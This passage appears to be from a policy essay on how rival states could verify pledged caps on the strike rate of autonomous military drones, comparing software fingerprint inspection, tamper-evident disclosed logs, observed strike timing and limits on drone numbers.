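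To check the squadron's cap, a rival has to know the limit set in the software and whether a person approved each strike beyond it. The second is harder to establish, because a capped force with a duty officer who approves strikes quickly can make twelve in an hour, and from across the border it looks the same as a force with no cap.

Inspection has worked well for limits on physical objects. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to each other's nuclear forces and check the number of warheads on selected missiles. A cap on the rate of autonomous action, however, is only a setting, and an operator could change it as soon as the inspectors leave.

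Inspectors could at least check that the software is the version the state declared, without reading it. The state would give them a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors would pick drones at random and compare the fingerprint of each one's software with the declared fingerprint. If 10 percent of the drones in a large force had altered software, a sample of 20 would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent did, the chance would be 18 percent.

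But a matching fingerprint shows only that the file is the declared one, not what it does, and the state may refuse to let anyone read it, as Türkiye insisted it could. The measuring equipment must also be trustworthy, because a rigged drone could report the right fingerprint while running something else. A simple counter in the release hardware would be easier to examine than the mission software, and its owner would have fewer secrets to protect. Even then, inspectors would learn nothing about undeclared drones.

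**Disclosed logs** could let an army answer the question about approval, though only after the event. Each entry could contain the fingerprint of the entry before it, so that nobody could remove or rewrite one without changing all the later fingerprints. Every day the army would send a neutral country the latest fingerprint, which would reveal nothing about the army's operations. If the squadron then hit a village across the border, the army could release the entries for that hour, and the neutral country could confirm that nobody had written them afterward.

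This prevents a state from inventing an innocent explanation once it knows what went wrong. It doesn't prevent false entries made at the time, such as an approval the software recorded when no officer was present. A signature from a device that only the officer holds would help, but the officer could lend it out or leave it plugged in. A state can also refuse to release the log, and after a deliberate attack it probably would. Investigators can still draw conclusions from a refusal, as the Canadian team did when Iran gave too little evidence about the airliner it had shot down.

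The Geneva draft of December 2025 provides only for internal investigations. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges about national practice could be a first step beyond that, and India asked for a similar forum. Neither proposal covers logs. The 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea offers an older model for discussing incidents. Under it, the two navies met every year to review dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft, without inspecting each other's vessels. The meetings continued through some very tense years of the Cold War.

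**Observed behavior** is evidence a neighbor can collect without cooperation, using radar, satellites and acoustic sensors to count explosions and measure the time between them. If the sixth strike follows the fifth by two seconds, probably nobody reviewed it in between, but a batch approval could explain the timing, so the evidence is only suggestive. Jamming can provide more evidence. An army that has cut every radio link to a group of drones knows that no new approval reached them. If the drones then exceed their cap, either they carried approvals from before the jamming or the cap isn't working.

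A pledge is easier to check in this way if its limit applies regardless of approval. A radar operator can check compliance with "no more than five strikes in any ten minutes, whoever approves them", whereas under "no more than five strikes without approval" an observer would have to guess whether further strikes had been approved. But the first pledge prevents officers from permitting more strikes, so a state under invasion would have to break it. It makes sense mainly for peacetime patrols or during a ceasefire that both sides hope to keep.

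In peacetime there is also very little to observe, because a squadron that never fires could have a cap of zero or no cap at all. A suspicious neighbor might send a few decoys across the border to see when the drones stop firing, and that could start the exchange the cap was supposed to contain.

| Method | What it can establish | Main way to defeat it | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The declared software is on the sampled drones | Change the setting afterward | Before a crisis |
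| Disclosed logs | What the force recorded, and that nobody rewrote it later | False entries, or refusal to disclose | Days or weeks after an incident |
| Observed behavior | How many strikes happened, and how fast | Claim that a person approved them | During a crisis |

For rivals who distrust each other, combining logs with observation is more realistic than inspecting software. Observers record the number and timing of strikes, and the army's log has to account for each one. If radar recorded twelve explosions but the log lists nine releases, the army has to explain the difference.

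Two states that want firmer assurance could limit hardware instead. If each side keeps no more than fifty single-use drones within range of the border, neither can make more than fifty attacks with them before bringing up others. Inspectors can count drones in a shed, and satellites can sometimes see the trucks and launchers that carry them. Small drones are easy to hide, so counting them would be much less reliable than counting missile silos. But moving several hundred drones to the border takes hours and gives the other side a chance to notice, whereas an officer can raise a rate limit from five to fifty in seconds.
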